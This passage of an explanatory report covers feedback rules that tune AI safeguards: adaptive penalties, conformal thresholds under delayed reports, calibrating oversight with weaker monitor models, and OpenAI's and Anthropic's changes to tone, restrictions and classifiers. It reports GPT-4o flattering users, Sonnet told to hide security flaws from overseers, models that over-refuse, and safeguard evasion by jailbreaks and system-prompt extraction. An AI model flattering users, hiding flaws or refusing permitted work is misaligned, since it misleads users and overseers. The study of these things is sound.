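| Full controller, delayed feedback | 64.4% | 57.0% | – |
| Full controller, timely feedback | 66.1% | 59.4% | 1.4% |

Here too, a delay of one interval removed about half of the benefit of updating the readings. The results don't show whether the delay made the controller swing between packages. The study tested only one length of delay, so it can't show how the loss grows with longer delays.

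The adaptive drift penalty, a rule much like Ziegler and colleagues', beat the best fixed package by about two percentage points. But that package was the best of only three, and a more careful search for a fixed penalty might have closed the gap.

The study also found that training runs can fail more often when a controller learns from a different controller's past decisions. When the earlier controller had often chosen settings that the new one would not, a risk estimate based on its record led to failures in 23.6 percent of training runs. An estimate that assumed the new controller would make the later decisions reduced this to 12.8 percent. A rule's forecasts can therefore be out of date even when its measurements are current, because the forecasts assume the behavior of an earlier rule.

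In the first simulated series, a simple threshold rule made more progress per unit of computing than a fixed-formula controller (2.83 against 2.34). A single test can be misleading, however. Over five series, the threshold rule averaged 1.35 against the controller's 2.19, and its violation rate ranged from zero to 49 percent.

### Whether overcaution can be undone

A penalty that overshoots can produce a model that refuses harmless requests. None of the experiments above tested whether such a model recovers when the penalty is reduced. Dai and colleagues came closest with weights of 5, 10 and 100, which improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. Each run kept its weight fixed, so the results don't show what lowering it later would have done.

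In the third round of Safe RLHF, a model that was already fairly safe became more helpful while most of its answers stayed harmless. This shows that helpfulness can still improve after safety training, at least in a model that had not first been made to refuse too much.

Safe RLHF penalizes the model in each round for drifting from the previous round's model. If one round made the model overcautious, the drift penalty in the next would pull it back towards that overcautious version, even with a lower penalty on harm. This is a reason to test recovery directly.

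Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets the balance between helpfulness and harm while the model is writing, so a developer can shift it toward helpfulness without retraining the model.

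## Safety thresholds that update themselves from delayed error reports

A feedback rule can also keep running after a system is deployed. The system makes a decision, its operators learn later whether it was an error, and the rule adjusts a threshold to hold the error rate at a chosen level. Statisticians have proved that some such rules meet their target in the long run, whatever data arrive. But the proofs concern the average error rate, which can meet the target even when the rate swings above and below it for long periods.

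### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule that much of this research builds on. Suppose a program predicts a number every day and adds a range that should miss the true number 10 percent of the time. It makes the range wide enough to have covered 90 percent of its past errors. If conditions change, past errors become a poor guide, so the rule adjusts the setting after every result:

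α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, and α(t) is the current setting, the share of past errors that the range leaves out. The signal err(t) is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ is the gain. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a short run might look like this:

| Step | Setting α(t) | Past errors covered | Result | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
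| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | hit | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89% | miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 93.5% | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | unlimited range | hit | −0.020 |

After three misses in a row, the setting is below zero and the range becomes unlimited for five steps, during which it can't miss. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be to block every request for a while.

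A setting above 1 gives an empty range, which always misses, so the setting can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. The setting is also its starting value minus γ times the running total of past deviations (this is integral control again), so that total can't grow forever. Gibbs and Candès derive the following limit for the first T steps:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ [max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (γT)

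With a starting value of 0.1 and the step size from their experiments, 0.005, the right side is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise.

In one test, Gibbs and Candès replayed vote forecasts for about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, ordered by time zone. The share of counties whose results fell within the forecast range dropped sharply at changes of time zone with a fixed setting, but stayed close to 90 percent with the adaptive rule, measured over 300 counties at a time. They warned that a large step size can make the ranges oscillate between too wide and too narrow, and they left delayed results to later research.

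### Adding terms to the controller

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, pointed out that the adaptive rule is a pure integral controller. They apply the same update directly to the threshold q, the largest forecast error that the range allows for:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (err(t) − α)

They call this proportional control, because each change in q is proportional to the latest deviation, and then add two terms. The first is a further integral term that responds steeply when the running total gets large, which helps if the step size η is too small. The second, used in place of a derivative term, is another forecasting model that predicts the size of the next error, so the range can widen before the misses begin.

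The second model helped with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, which could be checked only four weeks later. The official forecast's ranges were supposed to miss the actual number of deaths 20 percent of the time, but they missed in eight out of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. With the full controller, they missed in three of the ten. The researchers attribute the improvement to the second model, which had learned from errors in other states. Such a model only adds noise when the data have no predictable pattern.

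In forecasts of Amazon's share price, the hit rate oscillated around the 90 percent target under both the adaptive rule and the simpler update of q. Raising the adaptive rule's step size from 0.005 to 0.1 kept the hit rate very close to the target, but only because the rule often gave unlimited ranges. The recorded error rate can therefore stay steady while the threshold swings between extremes.

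### Calibrating an AI agent's caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used a similar rule to control how much an AI agent defers to weaker AI models that check its work. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. The weaker models, or overseers, score every action, including a safe default. An action's penalty Δ is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the default's. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

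U − λ × Δ

and the rule then updates the weight λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss(t) − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose an action has a utility of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, and the default has a utility of 0.2. At a weight of 0.3, the action scores 0.3, so the agent chooses it over the default. At a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.1, so the agent takes the default. The penalty doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so it also applies to an action that overseers consider safer than the default.

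The main experiment used 300 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the default. In about half the tasks, the researchers told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project.

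The last column of the table is a comparison calculated from the published figures. It shows the share of tasks that would be solved by using a weighted coin toss to choose between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set to produce the same share of flawed patches.

| Target | Flawed patches chosen | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | – |
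| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rule kept the rate of flawed patches close to most of its targets, but it solved only about one to four more tasks out of 300 than the coin toss would have. Meeting the target is weak evidence that the overseers can tell good patches from bad ones, because the rule can compensate for poor overseers by choosing the default more often.

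The overseers were more useful in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game with ethical choices. Without oversight, the agent made avoidable ethical violations in 21.5 percent of steps and earned a reward of 54. With oversight and a target of 15 percent, violations fell to 12.7 percent of steps and the reward rose to 55.5. Deciding by coin toss, at the same violation rate, would have earned about 46.

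Overman and Bayati also tested a sudden change by raising the share of tasks with a hidden flaw from 20 to 80 percent for 100 tasks, then lowering it again. With a target of 5 percent, the agent chose flawed patches in 6.7 percent of tasks before the increase, 6.1 percent during it and 3.8 percent after it. Another rule, which refitted its threshold to the whole history at every step, reached 18.2 percent during the increase. In all these experiments, the rule received the result of each decision immediately.

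### The bound for delayed reports

Overman and Bayati covered delay with a proof. If every loss becomes known within D decisions, then

average loss up to time t ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ(0))/η + D + 1] / (t + 1)

Here λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always takes the default, and λ(0) is the starting weight. Delaying the reports adds only D/(t + 1).

This holds because every decision after the last time the weight was below λ̄ is the default, which causes no loss. The weight at that time already includes all losses reported by then, so only the D + 1 most recent decisions, whose results may still be missing, can add to the excess.

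Suppose the target is 5 percent and (λ̄ − λ(0))/η is 9. With immediate reports, the bound after 1,000 decisions is 6 percent. With a delay of 90 decisions, it is 15 percent after 1,000 decisions and 5.1 percent after 100,000. The delay is measured in decisions rather than days, so a service that screens a million requests a day and confirms violations a week later has a D of seven million. The bound then allows seven million extra violations, though this is a worst case rather than a forecast.

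### Long strict and lax spells

The average can be on target even if the violations come in long bursts. Suppose every decision is a violation when the weight is below λ̄ and safe when it is at or above λ̄. The target is 10 percent, so each reported violation raises the weight by 0.9η and each reported safe decision lowers it by 0.1η. Once the rule has settled into a cycle, it behaves as follows:

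| Delay (decisions) | Violations in a row | Safe decisions in a row | Average violation rate | Worst rate over 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 25% |
| 99 | 111 | 999 | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, the weight keeps falling for 99 decisions after the violations begin, because the reports arriving are still from the safe period. It then takes 12 reported violations to raise the weight to the safe level. By then, 99 more violations have occurred but not been reported, and their reports later push the weight far higher than necessary. This is consistent with the bound, because each long strict period offsets the burst of violations before it.

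A smaller step size wouldn't help in this example, because it shrinks the fall and the rise of the weight equally. If the risk of a violation changed gradually with the weight, a smaller step size would reduce the swings, as in the linear model of the shower.

As with penalty multipliers, a long quiet period can make the rule slow to respond when errors return, because the basic algorithm sets no lower limit on the weight. In the software experiment, Overman and Bayati prevented this by not letting the weight fall below zero.

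*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes a rule that avoids correcting the same error repeatedly. If results arrive five steps late, the rule keeps five separate settings and uses them in turn. The result of each setting's previous use is then known before the rule adjusts and uses that setting again.

The drawback is slower learning, because each setting receives only a fifth of the results. The delay therefore multiplies the bound on the average instead of adding to it. With a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T without extra delay and 7,240/T with a delay of 40 steps. After 7,000 steps, the length of most of the simulations, the bound with delay is still above 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

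### Limits on error within a shorter period

The proof by Gibbs and Candès implies a limit on excess misses over any stretch of time. The setting can move by at most 1 + 2γ from one extreme to the other, where γ is the step size, so no stretch can contain more than (1 + 2γ)/γ misses beyond the number expected at the target rate. With a step size of 0.005, the limit is 202 extra misses. If the target is 10 percent, the miss rate over any 1,000 steps is therefore at most about 30 percent, but 200 misses in a row are still possible. A step size of 0.05 lowers the limit to 22 extra misses but makes the setting jump around more.

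*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) derives similar limits for late results. It compares the total deviation at the start and end of a period. According to the paper, the limits may be uninformative for periods of a fixed length.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a stronger guarantee by running several copies of a rule, each responsible for a different period. The guarantee limits *regret*, which is how much worse the method did than the best fixed threshold would have done. For all periods of k steps simultaneously, regret grows no faster than about √k, so the average regret per step shrinks as the period gets longer. But low regret isn't the same as a low error rate. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, call regret guarantees "less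 tangible" than guarantees on how often the ranges are right.

Another option is to add up only recent errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their integral term, which adds up all past errors, steadied the hit rate for Google's share price at first, but oscillations grew towards the end. They suspect that the total was near zero even when recent results were poor. They suggest a moving window but did not test one. A window that gives all recent results equal weight might cause its own cycle, as the 144-block window did for Bitcoin Cash.

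To measure the swings, El Halabi and Brandt recorded the worst error in any 100 or 250 consecutive steps and simulated sudden changes in the data. Hit rates generally fell further when the delay was longer, but recovery time was less predictable. After the largest shift in the average, the hit rate took 131 steps to recover with a delay of five steps and 114 with a delay of 40. The researchers had chosen the best step size for each delay, and a larger step size at the longest delays may explain the faster recovery. They also measured the hit rate over the last 100 steps, so even a brief failure could lower the measured rate for about 100 steps.

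The forecast ranges stayed too wide for a while after a period of unusually variable data, like a safeguard that stays strict after an attack is over.

In their other simulations, delay made no difference when successive forecast errors were unrelated, and a larger step size only made the ranges worse. When each error resembled the one before, a large step size helped as long as reports arrived before the resemblance faded. This suggests that a safeguard should react strongly to a month-old report only if patterns of misuse usually last longer than a month. Nobody seems to have tested this on a deployed safeguard.

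### When nobody learns the answer

We have assumed so far that every result eventually arrives. On a real service, many never do, and the effect depends on which error the rule is trying to limit. If the error is a harmful answer, a blocked request counts as safe without any review. If the error is a false positive, the operators need to know whether the blocked request was harmless, but they can't see what would have happened if it had been answered.

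A rule also allows more harm than intended when some violations go unreported. If only half are reported, a rule that holds reported violations at 1 percent allows an actual rate of 2 percent. Similarly, in Overman and Bayati's analysis of noisy reports, random errors that cancel out add a term that shrinks over time, but a constant bias never goes away.

One remedy is to check a random sample of cases and give each result more weight. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the step size by the probability of seeing the result, so if reviewers check 5 percent of cases, each checked case counts 20 times as much. With a step size of 0.005 and a 10 percent target, a single observed miss lowers the setting from 0.1 to 0.01. Sparse checking makes the threshold jump more unless the designer lowers the step size. Wang and colleagues also keep a long-run guarantee when results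 arrive only some of the time. But the weighting fails for blocked requests that nobody reviews, because their probability of being checked is zero.

Other methods learn from partial feedback on the system's own decisions. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system learns the correct label only if the set of labels it chose contains that label. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) requires feedback only on whether the choice succeeded. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies this approach to deciding when a model should decline to answer.

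Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system either decides a case itself, and never finds out whether the decision was right, or sends the case to a reviewer, who gives the correct label. The system picks cases for review at random. Each label shows how every possible threshold would have done on that case, including ones the system has never used.

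The system sends about 1/T^(1/3) of T cases to reviewers. For a million cases, that is 1 percent, or 10,000 labels. With 32 possible thresholds, the expected share of answers that include the correct label is then at most 4.7 percentage points below the designer's target. For 8,584 cases, that limit rises to 23 points.

The researchers tested the method on prompts sent to language models. For each prompt, a small classifier listed the categories it might belong to out of 14, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. Its single best guess was right for 79 percent of ordinary prompts but only 59 percent of prompts that people or programs had rewritten to evade safeguards. The method received labels for about 5 percent of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference received all of them. To include the correct category equally often, the method needed somewhat longer lists, a gap Skalse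 and colleagues call "surprisingly small". On the rewritten prompts, the lists from one setting averaged three categories and included the correct one 72 percent of the time. When a list contains both "safe" and a risk category, someone still has to decide whether to block the prompt.

This approach suits blocked requests because a reviewer can still read them, though the reviewer may not be able to tell what the user would have done with an answer.

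### Users who respond to the threshold

Skalse and colleagues' guarantee assumes a stream of cases fixed in advance. It covers prompts from someone who knows the classifier and the learning method, but not from users who change their requests after seeing what the system blocks. The researchers mention extending the guarantee to such users as a possibility.

The bounds of Gibbs and Candès and of Overman and Bayati hold even when users react, because the proofs work for any sequence of outcomes. Someone who waits for a lax period can't keep the long-run violation rate above the target, but can still choose when the violations happen. With a target of 5 percent, it takes 19 safe decisions to cancel the effect of one violation on the weight, so a group that regularly gets harmful requests through could keep the safeguard strict for everyone else. None of these experiments included users who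 adapted to the threshold, so the size of this effect is unknown.

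## ChatGPT's changes of tone and restrictions since 2025

OpenAI has repeatedly changed how ChatGPT talks to people and what it will discuss with them. Its staff decided on these changes case by case, without a published formula, so the company was at most following an informal feedback rule. OpenAI's public notes give dates for many of the changes, but whether the changes amount to oscillation must be inferred.

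### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI mentioned only "subtle changes" to how it responded. But the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behavior that researchers call *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction therefore came three days after the rollout began, and the full one about five days after.

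OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but the company published no measure of how much the flattery had increased.

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. This rollback was closer to a feedback rule, since the signal was an automatic count, but OpenAI did not publish the count or say how large an increase would lead to a rollback.

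### Why approval ratings missed the flattery

Before releasing the April update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The test results were generally good and the trial group seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update because of the trial group's response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

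The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 in user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

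| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Once user ratings count for more than about 29 percent, training favors flattery. A trial of user preferences is then likely to support the resulting model, because the trial measures much the same thing that the training rewarded.

The ratings arrived immediately but measured the wrong thing, so delay was not the problem here. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to win with flattery, but it takes longer to measure, so this better signal could slow later corrections.

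User feedback helped to reveal the fault after the release. OpenAI also had a written target in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, as saying that the document has an entire section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI did not routinely measure sycophancy. The company said it would add such a measurement to its launch tests and would allow behavior problems to block a launch even when user trials went well.

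### GPT-5's cooler manner

GPT-5 became the default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described its standard style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025), many users complained of shorter and less engaging answers, slower responses and tighter usage limits, and some suspected cost-cutting.

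OpenAI made GPT-4o available to paying users again five days after launching GPT-5. Eight days after the launch, it made GPT-5 warmer because users had found the model "too reserved and professional". The change added small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI called the difference subtle and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

The opposite complaint followed almost immediately. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy.

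On 10 August, while many people were asking for more warmth, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the delusions of people in a fragile state. He added that most users could tell fiction from reality but a small percentage could not. ChatGPT's single default tone had to suit both groups.

### Mental-health restrictions and the promised relaxation

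On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of the model, to recognize signs of distress better and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. ChatGPT had already been switching conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models. OpenAI judged that the updated GPT-5 Instant handled them just as well, and said mental-health experts had guided the work.

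Eleven days later, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that the plan also included erotica for verified adults from around December.

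OpenAI seems to have based this decision on user dissatisfaction and its own view that the risk had fallen. Altman gave no figures for either, so it is impossible to tell how far the restrictions had gone or how much they were meant to loosen.

OpenAI faced other pressures too. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that rivals such as xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots, while OpenAI was under scrutiny for ChatGPT's effects on mental health. A US senator was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. Altman responded to criticism of the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

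OpenAI carried out only part of the plan. It released GPT-5.1 four weeks later, on 12 November, and the Instant version was "warmer by default and more conversational". But the release notes don't record a general loosening of the mental-health restrictions. On 27 October, OpenAI had extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

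OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" for erotica from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes this to opposition from those three groups. A company spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, said other work mattered more to users, including improvements to the model's intelligence and personality. Both explanations may be true. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

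### Tighter rules for teenagers

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding safeguards, mostly for younger users. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. On 20 January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their stated age, account age and usage patterns. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by verifying their age with a selfie.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. At the end of October, the company tightened its limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) states that the firearms restrictions for teenagers apply even to a question that "appears harmless". OpenAI thus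 openly accepted some false positives for this group.

Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if its automated systems and reviewers detect signs of a serious suicide risk. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching paying users from the Instant model to a reasoning model, but kept the ability to switch them for safety purposes.

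### Repeated adjustments to the default manner

The table lists the main changes to ChatGPT's default manner, drawn mostly from OpenAI's release notes. The reason given for GPT-5.1 is from Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

| Date | Change | Signal or reason | Days since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o becomes more flattering | approval ratings, trial group | – |
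| 27 April 2025 | correction begins | early usage, user feedback | 3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 is more reserved | none given | 102 |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer | user feedback | 8 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant is warmer again | to be "more enjoyable to talk to" | 89 |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | smoother exchanges | 71 |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded" | to suit the conversation better | 19 |
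| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer caveats and dead ends | user feedback | 21 |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | none given | 13 |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives tighter answers with fewer needless emojis | none given | 50 |

OpenAI didn't publish the size of any of these changes. It also doesn't usually say in the notes when it first noticed a problem, so the last column is only a rough guide to the delay.

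A less noticeable fault can last longer. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long one setting of GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before answering. It restored the earlier level after 25 days, compared with three days for the first correction of GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI also gave users more control over ChatGPT's tone, which made it less important to get the default right. In November 2025 it added more preset styles, and in December it let users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emojis separately. A user who finds the default too cold can now make ChatGPT warmer for themselves without affecting anyone else. However, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after bringing it back, so people who wanted that model could no longer choose it.

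### Does the record show oscillation?

The best evidence for oscillation comes from reversals within a single model, because a change of model can't explain them. OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and then reversed the change. It released a reserved GPT-5 and then made it warmer. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and, 19 days later, more measured, although those two aims aren't exact opposites. OpenAI also announced in January 2025 that GPT-4o would use more emojis, and in March that the model was using fewer.

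GPT-5's reserved tone could also have been an overcorrection. After the April episode, OpenAI promised to refine its training to make its models less sycophantic, and the next default model seemed cold to many people. But the release notes don't connect the two, and users were also unhappy about GPT-5's speed and limits.

A company could hear opposite complaints after each change in tone even if it never overshot its target, which weakens them as evidence of overshooting. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that no single default could suit 500 million people. Any setting will be too warm for some users and too cold for others, and those who liked the old version have the most reason to complain after a change.

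The dates don't fit one delay either. In the shower model, a full cycle lasts four times the delay. OpenAI's quick corrections took three to eight days, which would produce cycles of about two weeks to a month. But the flattering GPT-4o and the reserved GPT-5 came about 15 weeks apart. If that was half a cycle, the delay was more than seven weeks. Retraining a model might take that long, but the release notes don't give the time. The changes between January and March 2026 were about three weeks apart, which on the same assumption would imply a delay of around ten days. Both estimates are unreliable because there were so few changes and no measurements of the model's manner between them.

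The default model also changed between April 2025 and May 2026, from GPT-4o through four versions of GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and each new model could differ in manner for reasons unrelated to earlier complaints. Competition and legal risk affected decisions as well. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. That December, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*.

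The restrictions look even less like an oscillation than the tone does. OpenAI announced a broad relaxation but dropped its most prominent part, and it kept adding safeguards for teenagers and people in distress. Counting announcements would show a swing towards leniency in October 2025 that may hardly have happened in practice. The reduction in caveats and dead ends in March 2026 may have been a real loosening, but OpenAI didn't say which topics it affected.

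The changes in ChatGPT's tone are consistent with some overcorrection, especially in April and August 2025, but they don't establish a repeating cycle. The April fault arose because the approval ratings were misleading, so reporting them faster would not have prevented it.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a fixed set of prompts run on every version and scored the same way each time. Some prompts could contain a bad plan or a false claim, to measure how often ChatGPT praises or agrees with it. Others could be harmless questions about mental health, to measure how often it refuses or switches to another model. A third group could describe real danger, to check whether fewer refusals also meant less protection.

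The oscillation reading would be supported if flattery rose and fell around a steady level. If flattery fell steadily while friendliness went up and down, OpenAI would have been adjusting two separate qualities. About 700 prompts per version might be enough to test this. With that many, a rise in flattering answers from 10 to 15 percent would be statistically significant about four times out of five.

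In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of the warmer GPT-5 with the version it had released a week earlier, but did not say how either compared with the flattering GPT-4o. If a company only compares each version with the last, increases in flattery that are each too small to detect can add up to a large one.

Outsiders can test models through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o remained available after its removal from ChatGPT. But the change of 22 January 2026 was to ChatGPT's system prompt, so a test through the API would probably miss it. Testers would need to use ChatGPT itself or obtain the exact system prompt for each date. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the April 2025 rollback, but comparing prompts doesn't measure how the model behaved.

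Even a perfect series of scores could show that the behavior swung without showing that delay caused it. To identify the cause, researchers would need OpenAI's internal records of when staff first saw each signal, what level they were aiming for, and when the correction reached users. If out-of-date data led staff to keep correcting after the behavior had returned to that level, delay would be the likely cause. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If that report included refusal rates measured the same way over time, it would help researchers track changes in restrictions.

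## Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published dates, reasons and some percentages for its changes to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, so its record is easier to follow than OpenAI's. But its staff, too, seem to have decided on each change separately. Its announcements contain no formula for the changes and no target for how many harmless requests the safeguards may block.

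Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organizations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has stronger *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block or reroute those they flag. The classifiers limit what users can get from the model, so they are separate from the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests.

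### How a request reaches a weaker model

SC Media reports that the cyber safeguards work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the first stage flags.

If the classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, so a block reduced the quality of the answer less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The original request remains in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again after the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything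 else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The rate also varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards far more often than a lawyer.

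Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the damage from a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around the safeguards, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier is very unlikely to get dangerous help. Fishing rules have a similar buffer when they start reducing catches at a trigger point well above the stock limit.

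### Moving a threshold or retraining the classifier

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. In this invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The trade-off between blocking harmless requests and letting harmful ones through doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

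| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Original | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| Retrained, harmful requests average 3 | 1 | 2% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 prevents most of the missed harmful requests, but the classifier then blocks half of all harmless ones. Retraining can help the classifier separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the last row, it misses as few harmful requests as the original did at threshold 0 and blocks no more harmless ones than the original did at threshold 1.

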